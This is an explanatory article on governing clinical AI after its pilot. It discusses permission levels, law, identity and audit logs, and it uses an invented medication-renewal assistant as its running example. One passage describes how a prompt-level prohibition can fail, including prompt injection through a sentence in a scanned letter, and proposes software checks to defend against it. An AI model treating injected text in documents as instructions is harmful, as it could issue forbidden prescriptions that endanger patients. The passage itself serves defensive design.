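# Governing clinical AI in daily use: permissions, identity, access, records, monitoring and escalation

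## What changes when clinical AI leaves the pilot

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that finds patterns in medical text, numbers, sound or images and uses them to help care for patients. A hospital usually tries such a system first in a pilot, a time-limited trial with few users, in which the builders watch closely and nobody has a duty to keep the system running. If the trial goes well, the hospital may move the system into production, or routine use in care, where staff and patients depend on it and the builders no longer watch each case. The program can stay the same, but almost everything around it changes, including who answers calls about it at night.

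A pilot mostly tests whether the system works. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) call this "evaluation" in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. (An EHR, or electronic health record, is the software that holds patients' records and through which clinicians place orders.) The paper uses "governance" to mean the continuing work of monitoring, changing and retesting a system for as long as people use it. A hospital can evaluate a system well and still have no one in charge of it a year later.

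### The kinds of clinical AI in use

Most American hospitals now use some AI. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to an American Hospital Association survey run from April to October 2025. They weighted the answers to represent the country and found that 81% of hospitals used AI. They also found that 77% used generative AI, the kind that produces new text, up from 32% in 2024. Hospitals that used AI did so for an average of about nine of the sixteen purposes listed in the survey. One person answered for each hospital, so the percentages measure how many hospitals have AI but not how many of their staff rely on it.

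Risk scores are the oldest kind of clinical AI. A model uses the patient's record to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the EHR shows the number or raises an alert. In the survey, 70% of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or likely course. Image-reading tools, which 55% used, flag a suspected fracture or brain bleed for a radiologist to review.

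Ambient scribes, at 73%, were the most common use. A scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and writes the visit note. It can make odd mistakes. One clinician told Shah and colleagues that their scribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Some scribes now do more than write notes. The one that Epic, the leading American EHR company, released in February 2026 also recommends orders, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*. Other tools draft replies to messages that patients send through the hospital's online portal, and 42% of hospitals had one.

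An AI agent goes further, using a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) to call other software and carry out the steps of a task. One Epic tool reads a chest X-ray report that advises follow-up, enters the finding in the patient's record and schedules the appointment, according to the company's chief medical officer in TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. A mistaken appointment is then already in the calendar, whereas an error in a draft note stays in the draft until someone reads it. Oracle Health, a competitor, has added automated order creation to its own agent, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features*. Since October 2026, Epic's agents have also been able to perform tasks in other companies' applications, as Landi reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools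 with third-party apps* (2026). Epic plans incoming and outgoing agent connections for 2027, but who will control access is still under discussion, according to Deans (2026) in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*.

### A medication-renewal assistant

An invented hospital network uses a medication-renewal assistant, an AI agent that handles 5,000 requests a month. (Utah has a real pilot of AI renewals.) A patient who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks for more tablets through the portal. The assistant looks up the prescription, the patient's other medicines and allergies, the last visit and the latest blood tests. It then asks the patient whether the dose is still one tablet a day, whether they have had any dizziness or swelling, and whether another doctor has changed anything.

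If the chart and the patient's answers agree and fall within the network's rules, the assistant drafts a renewal, which has no effect until a clinician signs it. If the patient mentions a swollen lip, or the last kidney test is too old, the assistant passes the case to a clinician and gives the reason.

Suppose the network piloted the assistant for three months in one clinic, with twelve volunteer clinicians making 100 requests a month in total. A fault that affects one request in a thousand, such as misreading a dose when a specialist's letter contradicts the medication list, would have about a 74% chance of never appearing in those 300 requests (0.999^300). In production, the same fault would occur about five times a month. A pilot without errors is therefore weak evidence that rare errors are absent, and the network needs another way to catch them.

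### Pilot and production compared

The two settings differ in at least nine respects, and each pilot arrangement makes its own kind of trouble if it outlives the pilot.

| | Pilot | Production | What goes wrong if the pilot's arrangement stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Twelve interested volunteers | Every prescriber, including temporary staff and sceptics | People who never learned the assistant's limits sign its drafts |
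| Who notices errors | Builders, who read every case | Busy staff, patients and pharmacists, with a set place to report | Reports sit in one developer's inbox, and nobody connects five clinics' complaints |
| Credentials | A developer's login or a shared account | The assistant's own identity, with access only to what a renewal needs | Thousands of chart readings carry the developer's name, and her departure cuts off the service |
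| Logging | Debugging files that the builders can edit | An audit log: a protected, time-ordered record of who or what read, wrote or did something | After a wrong dose, nobody can reconstruct the case |
| Model updates | Builders change things as they spot problems | A named person approves each change after testing | Behaviour shifts overnight, and nobody knows which patients the new version affected |
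| Nights and weekends | The assistant is off, or builders look on Monday | Someone on call can suspend it | A Friday-evening fault runs all weekend |
| Fallback | The old renewal process still runs alongside | A rehearsed manual process with staff to run it | An outage sends every request to a team that no longer exists |
| Owner | The project lead, informally | A named system owner, who answers for the assistant and may suspend it | Clinicians, IT staff and the vendor each wait for the others to act |
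| Funding or champions leave | The trial ends and few people notice | A running budget, a deputy and a plan for retiring the system | The assistant runs on without maintenance, or stops without warning |

Duke University Health System moved a clinical AI tool beyond its pilot in July 2026, and several of the rows match what happened there. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, Scout, which searches one patient's record and answers questions with citations. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, so a renewal assistant is the harder case. Apart from the participants in a randomised trial, its first users were 213 people who had already worked with the institute that built it. On 9 July Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts, on condition that each user took a course that averaged about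 11 minutes. Weekly users rose from 317 to 1,299 within two weeks.

Friendly early users are good at finding faults, and Duke's found one directly relevant to renewals. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task saw that the model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. A hurried prescriber, forty drafts into a session, seems very unlikely to catch it. The institute told the model to copy medication details word for word and do no dose arithmetic, and no affected text reached a chart. After a separate defect in May, the institute built error reporting into the application because it could no longer sort problems quickly enough through informal channels.

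Duke also provides examples for the rows on credentials and logging. A security review between January and April 2026 found that Scout's stand-alone version relied on the EHR to decide which records a user could open and made no check of its own. One access group had grown past 500 people, too many for the existing periodic review. The logs needed independent verification, so the institute began sending them to a system that Duke keeps for protected health information. Testers tried to pull data across from one patient to another and failed. Two counts of Scout's users differ by 101 people, 96 of them from the pilot period before the general launch. Yeh and colleagues explain that the earliest routes to access had the least systematic records.

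The most useful evidence on model updates comes from Shah and colleagues, who tested seven versions of an AI scribe on 823 cases. The lead author works for Canvas Medical, which makes the scribe. The first four versions, which differed in instructions and structure, had median quality scores of 83% to 84%. The fifth used newer language models from outside suppliers, and the median rose to 95%. The biggest change in quality therefore coincided with a change in a component that the team did not build. The next such change may not improve quality, and a hospital may have little say in its timing. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals that generate portal messages with AI relied solely on their EHR company's tool.

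A builder who monitors the system from nine to five on weekdays covers 40 of the week's 168 hours, but not nights or weekends. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, a fault that starts at five on Friday affects about 440 of them before nine on Monday. Patients probably write less at weekends, but even half that number would be a lot to deal with on Monday.

Duke's estimated weekly bill for the language models behind Scout rose from about $4,000 just before launch to almost $12,000 at its peak three weeks later, not including staff costs. An innovation grant can cover these costs temporarily, but after that they have to come out of someone's regular budget.

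### What the research on deployed systems contains

The literature gives little indication of how many hospitals have made the production arrangements work. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 reviews of clinical AI after development, drawn from a search of four databases up to 28 February 2026. The reviews repeatedly recommended that hospitals monitor AI after release, but reported much less about hospitals doing so. One review, by Andersen and colleagues, found 39 sources on monitoring, of which only nine described a method that had been tested or implemented in clinical care. Another, by Khan and colleagues, compared 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI and found that 84% dealt with planning and 24% with improvement after deployment.

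The neglect matters because a widely used tool can still perform poorly. El Arab and colleagues cite an outside test of Epic's sepsis score, which many hospitals were already using. The test found that the score was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it and could burden staff with alerts.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of primary studies by much the same team, searched the same databases to the same date, found 1,214 records and kept 18 studies. Only a few observed AI in live use. The others included trials that hid the output from clinicians, work on monitoring methods, and studies of how hospitals organise oversight. Radiology and rich countries dominated the sample. The team treated the studies of language models in radiology as safety tests before deployment, so those studies offer little help to a network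 that wants to know how to monitor a renewal assistant.

These two reviews share a lead author, a set of databases and a cut-off date, so they are not independent confirmations. The review of primary studies also did not systematically search preprints, vendor documents or hospitals' internal reports, so it would miss a hospital that monitors its AI well but never publishes. The reviews support only the conclusion that the published evidence contains plenty of advice but no proven monitoring programme that the renewal network could copy.

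Part of the explanation may lie in the difference between infrastructure and governance. In *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, Tian (2026) followed three AI services at one large hospital in Hebei, China, over 18 months. Tian defines infrastructure as the technical base, meaning data feeds, computing power, connections between systems and access control. Governance is how decisions and responsibility are allocated, including who authorises use, answers for it and oversees updates. In the renewal network, the link that delivers kidney results to the assistant is part of the infrastructure, while governance covers who switches the assistant off when that link breaks.

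The Hebei hospital ran into both. Laboratory data arrived in inconsistent formats, and staff reconciled them by hand until the departments agreed on standard interfaces. Engineers could fix that infrastructure problem. But authority over model updates was also unclear, which more computing power would not have solved, and the hospital suspended one service until it had settled who had it.

Tian draws a bold conclusion from this: governance grows out of use, and many pilots fail because they end before friction forces people to decide who is responsible. The evidence is one service that lasted more than a year and completed over 24,000 patient interactions in five departments. This shows that the service could be sustained, but not that it was safe or that patients did better, and there was no comparison hospital. Duke's experience also counts against a strong version of the claim, since a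 formal review there found gaps in access and logging before thousands of people could use the system. Tian also wants ownership and the limits of use fixed before a system goes live, so the disagreement is over how much else can wait. For prescriptions, the power to stop the system should also be in place before launch.

### Questions about a single case

Suppose the patient on lisinopril reaches the emergency department six weeks after a renewal, with a dangerously high potassium level. The family wants to know what happened, and so does the hospital's lawyer. Average accuracy is no use to them. The network has to be able to answer five questions about that one renewal:

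- What did the network allow the assistant to do? It matters whether the rules that day let it draft a renewal when the last kidney test was fourteen months old.
- For whom did it act? The request came from a patient, but the order needed a particular clinician's authority, and a shared account would hide whose.
- What did it see and do? The answer includes the test results it retrieved, any it failed to retrieve, the patient's replies, the version of the model and the exact draft.
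- Who checked? A signature gives a name and a time. Whether the clinician opened the laboratory results before signing is a separate fact.
- Who could have stopped it? Someone had the power to reject this draft, and someone had the power to suspend the assistant if the same fault had already appeared elsewhere. Both needed to know that they had it.

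## Deciding what the AI may do, and what it may never do

If the lisinopril patient's family asks what the network allowed the assistant to do, "it renews medications" is too vague an answer. It leaves open whether the assistant could change a dose, advise the patient or send an order to the pharmacy on its own. Before the first patient uses the system, the network needs to state in writing whether the assistant may do each of these tasks.

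### Five permission levels

A permission level fixes what an AI system may do in one named task. The renewal assistant needs all five:

- **Support:** the AI finds or arranges information and proposes nothing about care. The assistant lists the patient's last three potassium results.
- **Draft:** the AI writes a text or order that has no effect until a person signs it. The assistant prepares a renewal of lisinopril at the existing dose.
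- **Recommend:** the AI proposes a clinical decision and a clinician decides. The assistant suggests a lower dose because the patient's kidney function has worsened.
- **Automate:** the AI acts within set limits without prior human approval of the case. The assistant tells the patient that the request has arrived, and moves any request that mentions a swollen lip to the front of a clinician's queue.
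- **Never:** the network forbids the action and the software around the AI blocks it. The assistant cannot renew an opioid.

If a network gave the whole product one level, either a clinician would have to approve every acknowledgement message or nobody would approve the doses. *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026) makes a similar point about referrals, drawing on a conference talk by a product manager at Oracle. Software that handles a referral may read a document, suggest a destination, place the case in a queue and update a record. The phrase "automating intake" covers all four actions, but only some of them change anything.

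Drafting can be hard to distinguish from recommending, because even an unchanged renewal contains a decision that the patient should keep taking the drug. In the invented network, clinicians made that decision in advance by writing rules (a kidney test within twelve months, no new symptoms), and the assistant applies them. If the assistant chose between two doses, it would be recommending, even though the unsigned order on the screen would look the same. A draft order that needs only a click may also sway a busy prescriber more than a recommendation in the margin.

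### How the American Medical Association's classes compare

The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes the codes American clinicians use to bill for their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which its coding panel revised in May 2026, sorts AI services into three classes and divides the third into three levels. These categories only roughly match the permission levels.

| AMA class | What the software produces | Nearest permission level |
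|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, with no new score and no conclusion | Support |
| Augmentative | A new score, index or category that contributes to the patient's care, with no independent interpretation | Support, or recommend if the hospital ties an action to the score |
| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended diagnosis or action, which a clinician accepts or rejects | Recommend |
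| Autonomous, Level II | An impending action, which a clinician has a reasonable chance to stop | Automate |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that the software starts and continues unless a clinician intervenes | Automate |

The word "autonomous" can therefore mislead a buyer. At Level I, the software does nothing to the patient until a clinician agrees, but at Level II it acts by default, even if the clinician doesn't respond. A hospital that reads "with physician oversight" in a brochure should ask what happens when the physician does nothing.

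The two schemes also serve different purposes. The AMA classifies a software output for billing, so the class stays the same wherever the product is used, whereas a permission level applies to one task in one hospital, which can lower it at any time. The AMA has no class for forbidden actions, and a visit note or a reply to a patient has no obvious place in its scheme. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the classes were revised partly because applicants and reviewers wanted a clearer border between assistive and augmentative.

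### Limits that the law already sets

Some levels are out of reach whatever a hospital thinks of the software.

**Device law.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and these include some software. In 2016 Congress removed certain decision-support software from the definition of a device. The agency explains how it reads that exclusion in guidance from January 2026, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which was still the final version on its website in September. Under the four criteria that FDA (2026) sets out, software escapes the definition only if it:

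1. does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system;
2. displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines;
3. supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement; and
4. enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

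The fourth criterion is the most useful for a hospital, even when the hospital has no legal question to settle. FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, name the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and show what is known and unknown about the patient. For a lisinopril draft, the screen would need to show the latest potassium and kidney results with their dates, the renewal rule each one met, and any expected result that was missing. The prescriber could not review the draft from a green tick marked "safe to renew" alone.

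Urgent uses fail this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to check. An alert that analyses a patient's record to detect sepsis is therefore a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from ordinary clinical data, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency still has not explained when a decision becomes "time-critical". It is therefore unclear whether the FDA would regulate a warning that potassium may become dangerous within three days.

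Software that gives a single specific answer fails the third criterion. However, as the heart-risk example also illustrates, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The rules differ for software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers. It meets the definition of a device, although other FDA policies exempt some of it from enforcement. The renewal assistant is collecting information when it asks about dizziness, but it is giving medical advice if it tells the patient that the dizziness is harmless. The network's lawyers should know before the assistant gives patients advice of that kind.

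The guidance is not binding. Whether software counts as a medical device does not determine its permission level, because a hospital can use an authorised device badly and software outside the definition of a medical device can be inaccurate.

**Therapy.** Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. The law lets therapists use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, including drafting therapy notes. AI may also recommend treatment plans, but a licensed professional must review and approve them. It may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own.

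California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars state-regulated health plans and insurers from using software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

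These limits could change. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes a December 2025 presidential order that directs federal agencies to look for state AI laws that conflict with national policy. The order raises the possibility of lawsuits over those laws, but it does not remove the states' authority over medical practice. A hospital that works in several states still needs a lawyer to recheck the list regularly.

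**Prescribing.** State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals, the news agency AP reported in 2026. Utah has waived its rules for a trial of automated renewals, Texas and Wyoming have also waived rules for medical AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licences for AI medical services. Without such a waiver, the renewal network cannot raise lisinopril above draft, however accurate the assistant becomes. Even a state waiver may not be enough. The company in Utah regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts told AP that it had moved into an area that the FDA regulates.

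### Six questions for assigning a level

Where the law leaves a choice, the hospital first has to describe the task narrowly, including its inputs, its outputs and what happens next. "Renew an unchanged prescription for a blood-pressure drug in an adult whose last kidney test was normal" is narrow enough to judge, unlike "manage medications". The people who do the task, and at least one person who deals with its failures, can then answer six questions.

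1. How severe is the worst plausible error? A typing mistake in an appointment reminder wastes a morning. A tenfold dose can kill.
2. Can anyone reverse it? Staff can cancel an order until the pharmacy dispenses the drug, and nobody can cancel a tablet that the patient has swallowed.
3. How much time passes before harm? High potassium may develop over weeks. A missed stroke leaves hours at most.
4. Would someone notice the error? A patient will probably query a tablet of the wrong colour but has no way to see that the AI skipped a blood test.
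5. Does the reviewer have information that did not come through the AI? A clinician who was in the room can correct a visit note from memory.
6. How good is the local evidence? The vendor's test in another hospital says little about this hospital's patients, records and staff.

The first three answers determine the most the AI may be allowed to do. If the worst error is severe, irreversible and fast, the AI should not act alone, and in some tasks it should not act at all. The fourth and fifth answers show whether human approval would protect anyone. Suppose the assistant misreads the dose in five renewals a month. Prescribers who see the specialist's original letter might catch four of them, while those who see only the assistant's summary, which repeats the mistake, might catch none. Both arrangements are labelled "draft", but the second is close to automation because prescribers approve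 renewals without the information they need to check them. Josephson suggests asking whether the reviewer can see the source, see the AI's uncertainty and correct a suggestion before it enters the workflow.

Whether the hospital may use the ceiling yet depends on the last answer. If reviewers check 300 pilot renewals thoroughly and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of cases. At 5,000 requests a month, a 1% rate would mean 50 serious errors a month. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 cases without finding a serious error, which is six months of the network's entire traffic.

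It is better to let one bad answer keep a task at a lower level than to add up scores for the six answers. A total would let excellent evidence offset an irreversible harm, or an easy correction offset the fact that nobody would know to make it. The group should also write its reasons beside the level so that a later group can disagree with them.

The FDA is considering something similar for device makers. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, places software on a grid. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the axes as how independently the software directs or takes action and how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics,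 gives some of the agency's examples. Automatically prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than automatically starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower its rank.

The grid captures independence and severity well, but a hospital also needs to know whether its own staff would notice an error. The grid is also far from being a rule. The FDA presents the paper as a basis for discussion, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it leaves open which functions are devices and how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026)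 endorses the two axes but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

### Eight tasks and their levels

The levels below are starting points for a hospital with ordinary staffing and no unusual legal waiver. Another hospital could reasonably choose different levels in several rows, particularly if its reviewers have more or less information to work with.

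| Task | Level | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a chart | Support | A missing allergy can be serious, and omissions are hard to spot. The clinician can open the chart, so every statement should link to its source. |
| Write a visit note | Draft | A false diagnosis can follow a patient for years, but the clinician heard the conversation and can correct the note before signing. |
| Reply to a patient's message | Draft | False reassurance can delay care, and the patient may have no means of recognising it. The AI may send a fixed acknowledgement on its own. |
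| Renew a blood-pressure drug | Draft | Most errors take days or weeks to do harm and a new order can correct them. Symptoms or blood results may have changed, and a licensed person must prescribe. |
| Renew a controlled drug, such as an opioid | Never | Errors can feed dependence or cause an overdose. Some patients have a reason to give false answers, and the chart may omit other prescribers. The AI passes the request to a clinician. |
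| Raise a sepsis alert | Recommend | Hours matter, and false alarms wear staff down. Staff can examine the patient, which gives them independent information. Treatment orders stay with the clinician. |
| Report a scan as normal | Draft | A missed cancer may stay hidden for months. The radiologist has the images and must look at them before signing. |
| Refuse insurance cover | Never | A refusal can stop treatment, and a sick person may not have the strength to appeal. The AI may gather documents for the professional who decides. |

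Normal scans are perhaps the hardest case. Most screening scans are normal, so automating those reports would save radiologists a great deal of time. But while somebody checks a scan that the AI wrongly flags as abnormal, nobody looks again at one it wrongly reports as normal, so the most harmful error is also the one people are least likely to find. Under American law, software may turn a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary without the FDA enforcing its device rules, but the FDA treats software that analyses the image itself as a device.

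The sepsis alert gets "recommend" permission even though its users have little time, because a nurse can go to the bedside and check the patient. This works only if the alert is accurate enough to justify the trip. Epic's sepsis score did poorly in an outside test, so a hospital should answer the sixth question before it switches an alert on.

Splitting a task often resolves a dispute about its level. An insurer might let software find the evidence that supports a treatment but reserve every refusal for a physician. The renewal network might separate patients with recent, normal blood tests from other patients. For those other patients, the assistant could stay at the support level, collecting results while a clinician writes the order from scratch.

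### LumineticsCore, an authorised autonomous device

Some clinical software already works without a clinician approving each result. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* explains that staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes and the software gives a result immediately, with no specialist reading the images. According to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, the software prompts a referral to an eye specialist if it detects more than mild disease, and otherwise recommends another screening in a year.

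The manufacturer Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* limits the device to people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. It excludes pregnant patients and anyone who reports blurred vision, floaters or uncorrectable loss of sight. These exclusions account for much of the device's safety, because they remove the patients whom a year's wait after a wrong answer could harm most.

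The evidence fits the task closely. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics and compared the software with expert graders who used more detailed imaging. The software found 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). It produced a result for 96.1% of participants. Sensitivity exceeded the 85% target, although its 95% confidence interval reached down to 81.8%.

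Among 1,000 people like those in the trial, all with readable photographs, about 238 would have more than mild disease. The software would refer 208 of them and miss 30. It would also refer about 71 people unnecessarily. Of the 721 people told to come back in a year, roughly one in 24 would have disease that needed attention sooner. That is a real drawback, but annual screening gives the clinic another chance to find those 30 people, and the alternative for many patients is no eye examination at all.

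Changing the equipment calls for new evidence. When the manufacturer paired its software with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye, it ran another prospective study at eight primary care sites, reported in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) also tested a competing system, AEYE-DS, for the same task in three studies with more than 1,200 patients, reported in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Several of the researchers work for the system's maker.

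A renewal assistant has few of these advantages. It reads free text from patients and specialists, handles many drugs with different dangers, and has no single reference test to show whether a renewal was right. The retinal devices support automating a closed question with a fixed input and a small set of answers, but they provide little evidence about software that must work out which question to ask.

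### The argument over autonomy

The first argument for autonomy is that waiting harms patients. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets on a Thursday may go without them until someone signs the prescription on Monday. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that systematic screening prevents 95% of vision loss from diabetic retinopathy, but that many people are not screened because of too few specialists, missed appointments and missing referrals. Adam Oskowitz, co-founder of Doctronic, the company in Utah's trial, told AP that automating routine work could let doctors manage thousands more patients. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank, says much of the resistance to autonomy comes from economic interests and concerns about jobs.

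Alan Smith, a family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, objects on clinical grounds. Speaking for himself, he told AP that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed. A blood thinner that was right in January may be dangerous in July if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. The patient may not know about the ulcer, and a chatbot cannot notice that someone looks pale.

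Smith's point is strong when an automated renewal replaces a visit, but weaker when it replaces a doctor's approval from the same chart, because a doctor who doesn't see the patient will miss the ulcer too. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how a given clinic handles renewals now, which the clinic can find out. If its prescribers regularly stop or change drugs at renewal, automation would remove a working safeguard. If they approve nearly everything within seconds, the safeguard may already be gone, and a rule about how recently someone must have examined the patient could be a better remedy.

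Accountability is harder to settle with numbers. When a clinician signs a draft, a licensed person has taken responsibility for the order. When software issues it, the hospital, the vendor and the model supplier may each tell the patient that the others are responsible. According to Sheppard Mullin, the rules on liability for AI's part in care decisions are not yet fully settled. The maker of LumineticsCore accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement. A hospital that wants to automate a task could reasonably ask its vendor for the same. If the vendor refuses to accept liability for unsupervised output, the hospital can take that refusal into account when it assesses the risk.

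For the invented network, these arguments favour letting the assistant draft lisinopril prescriptions but not sign them, while automating the work around them. The assistant can collect results, chase missing blood tests and sort urgent requests at any hour. Much of the delay may come from that preparation, and clinicians would still sign every prescription if it were automated.

### Turning "never" into a rule in software

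Suppose the network's developers write "never renew opioids" in the assistant's prompt, the instructions that the language model receives along with the patient's message and chart. The model will probably follow this instruction nearly every time. But it generates likely text based on all of its input, so the instruction makes a forbidden renewal less likely without ruling it out. If 100 of the month's 5,000 requests concern controlled drugs and the instruction fails once in 200 such requests, the assistant will draft a forbidden renewal about every two months.

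An instruction to the model can fail if the patient uses an unfamiliar brand name, or if a scanned letter contains a sentence that the model treats as a new instruction (an attack called prompt injection when someone does it deliberately). A supplier's update may also change how the model responds to its instructions. Innolitics reports that the FDA's proposed tests would check whether software stays within its task in these kinds of situations. Such tests are worth running, but a model that passes 1,000 attempts can still fail on the next. Duke instructs its chart-search tool to copy medication details word for word. That instruction has the same weakness if nothing outside the model checks the copy.

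A firm "never" needs ordinary software between the model and the health record. In the renewal network it could work like this:

1. The assistant cannot write an order directly. It sends a structured request to a separate program, with the patient, drug code, dose, quantity and intended action.
2. The program looks up the drug code in the pharmacy's own list of controlled drugs and ignores the model's description of the drug.
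3. If the code is on the list, the program rejects the request, whatever reason the model gives, and places the case in a clinician's queue.
4. If the code is missing or unknown, the program rejects the request as well.
5. Before release and after every change, staff send forbidden requests straight to the program and confirm that it blocks them.

The model can still misunderstand the patient, but its arguments cannot change the program's decision, because the program does not take them as input. Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026) propose a similar design for hospital agents in *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems*, where software enforces written policies and agents take no autonomous action in safety-critical tasks. They work for a company in the field and used synthetic patient data, so their paper describes how such a system could be built but does not prove that it prevents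 harm in a hospital.

Some prohibitions are hard to enforce with an automatic check. A program can easily recognise a drug code, but it cannot reliably recognise every sentence that might reassure a patient about a dangerous symptom. The network can instead let the assistant send only messages that clinicians have already approved, and hold everything else as a draft. If the network cannot express a prohibition as a check on a code, a field or a fixed list, it should assume that the prohibition will sometimes fail and lower the permission level of the surrounding task.

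The assistant's only route to the record also has to go through the checking program. If the assistant still has a developer's login from the pilot, it can use that account to place the opioid order without the program checking it against the rule.

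## Giving the AI an identity and limiting its access

If the renewal assistant still runs on a developer's login, the health record system treats its requests as the developer's. A hospital needs two controls to fix this, authentication and authorisation. Authentication establishes who is making a request, usually by checking a password, a device or a cryptographic key. Authorisation decides whether that user may do what they have asked to do. At a hospital pharmacy, the photo on a nurse's badge confirms who she is, and a list of approved staff determines whether she may open the controlled-drug cupboard.

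When a clinician reads a chart, the log has to record the clinician and the patient. When an AI assistant looks up a potassium result, the log has to record the assistant, the person it acted for and the patient whose result it read. These parties have different rights. For example, a patient may read her own results but may not write a prescription, while a clinician may prescribe but should not open a neighbour's chart.

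### Borrowed logins, shared accounts and separate identities

The quickest way to give the assistant access is to let it use a clinician's login, say Dr Lund's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the American government's standards institute, describes this as a common pattern and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability, particularly where people share health information. If Dr Lund's login is used to open forty charts at three in the morning, nobody can tell from the log whether she was working late, the assistant opened them or someone had stolen her password. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out borrowed logins and points out that the agent also gets access to everything the person can reach.

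Another option is a service account, which belongs to software and which several programs often share. The log then doesn't name Dr Lund, but it shows only that "the integration account" read the chart. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* explains that when someone later questions an action by a shared administrator account, no entry records who wanted it or who approved it. *Machine Identity Management*, from the consultancy SPR, adds that sharing an account makes it hard to suspend one agent without interrupting the other systems that use it. The renewal network might have to either leave a faulty assistant running or interrupt its laboratory feed.

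In the remaining design, the assistant has its own identity, and each request also names the person the assistant is acting for. Thakker recommends this for any agent that does a task for one person. The agent can then do only what both it and that person are permitted to do, and the log contains both names.

Renewals complicate that rule. The patient has no right to write orders, so the overlap between her rights and the assistant's doesn't include drafting, and the authority to draft has to come from someone else. During the day, a clinician can open the request and ask for a draft. Overnight, the network's standing rules let the assistant prepare a draft for a named prescriber. The assistant is then doing what Thakker calls a job for the business, and the patient's sign-in establishes only who asked and which chart to open.

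| | Borrowed clinician login | Shared service account | Separate identity with delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log shows | Dr Lund read the chart, whether or not she did | An account read the chart, for nobody in particular | The assistant read the chart for this patient's request and drafted an order for Dr Lund |
| What a thief can reach | Everything Dr Lund can open | Everything that any program on the account needs | One patient's relevant data, for a few minutes |
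| What happens when staff shut it off | Dr Lund loses access too | Other programs stop | Only the assistant stops |

The last column is true only if the network also keeps the assistant's access narrow. If an assistant had its own identity but permanent access to every chart, a breach would be clearly logged but very large.

### One renewal from sign-in to expiry

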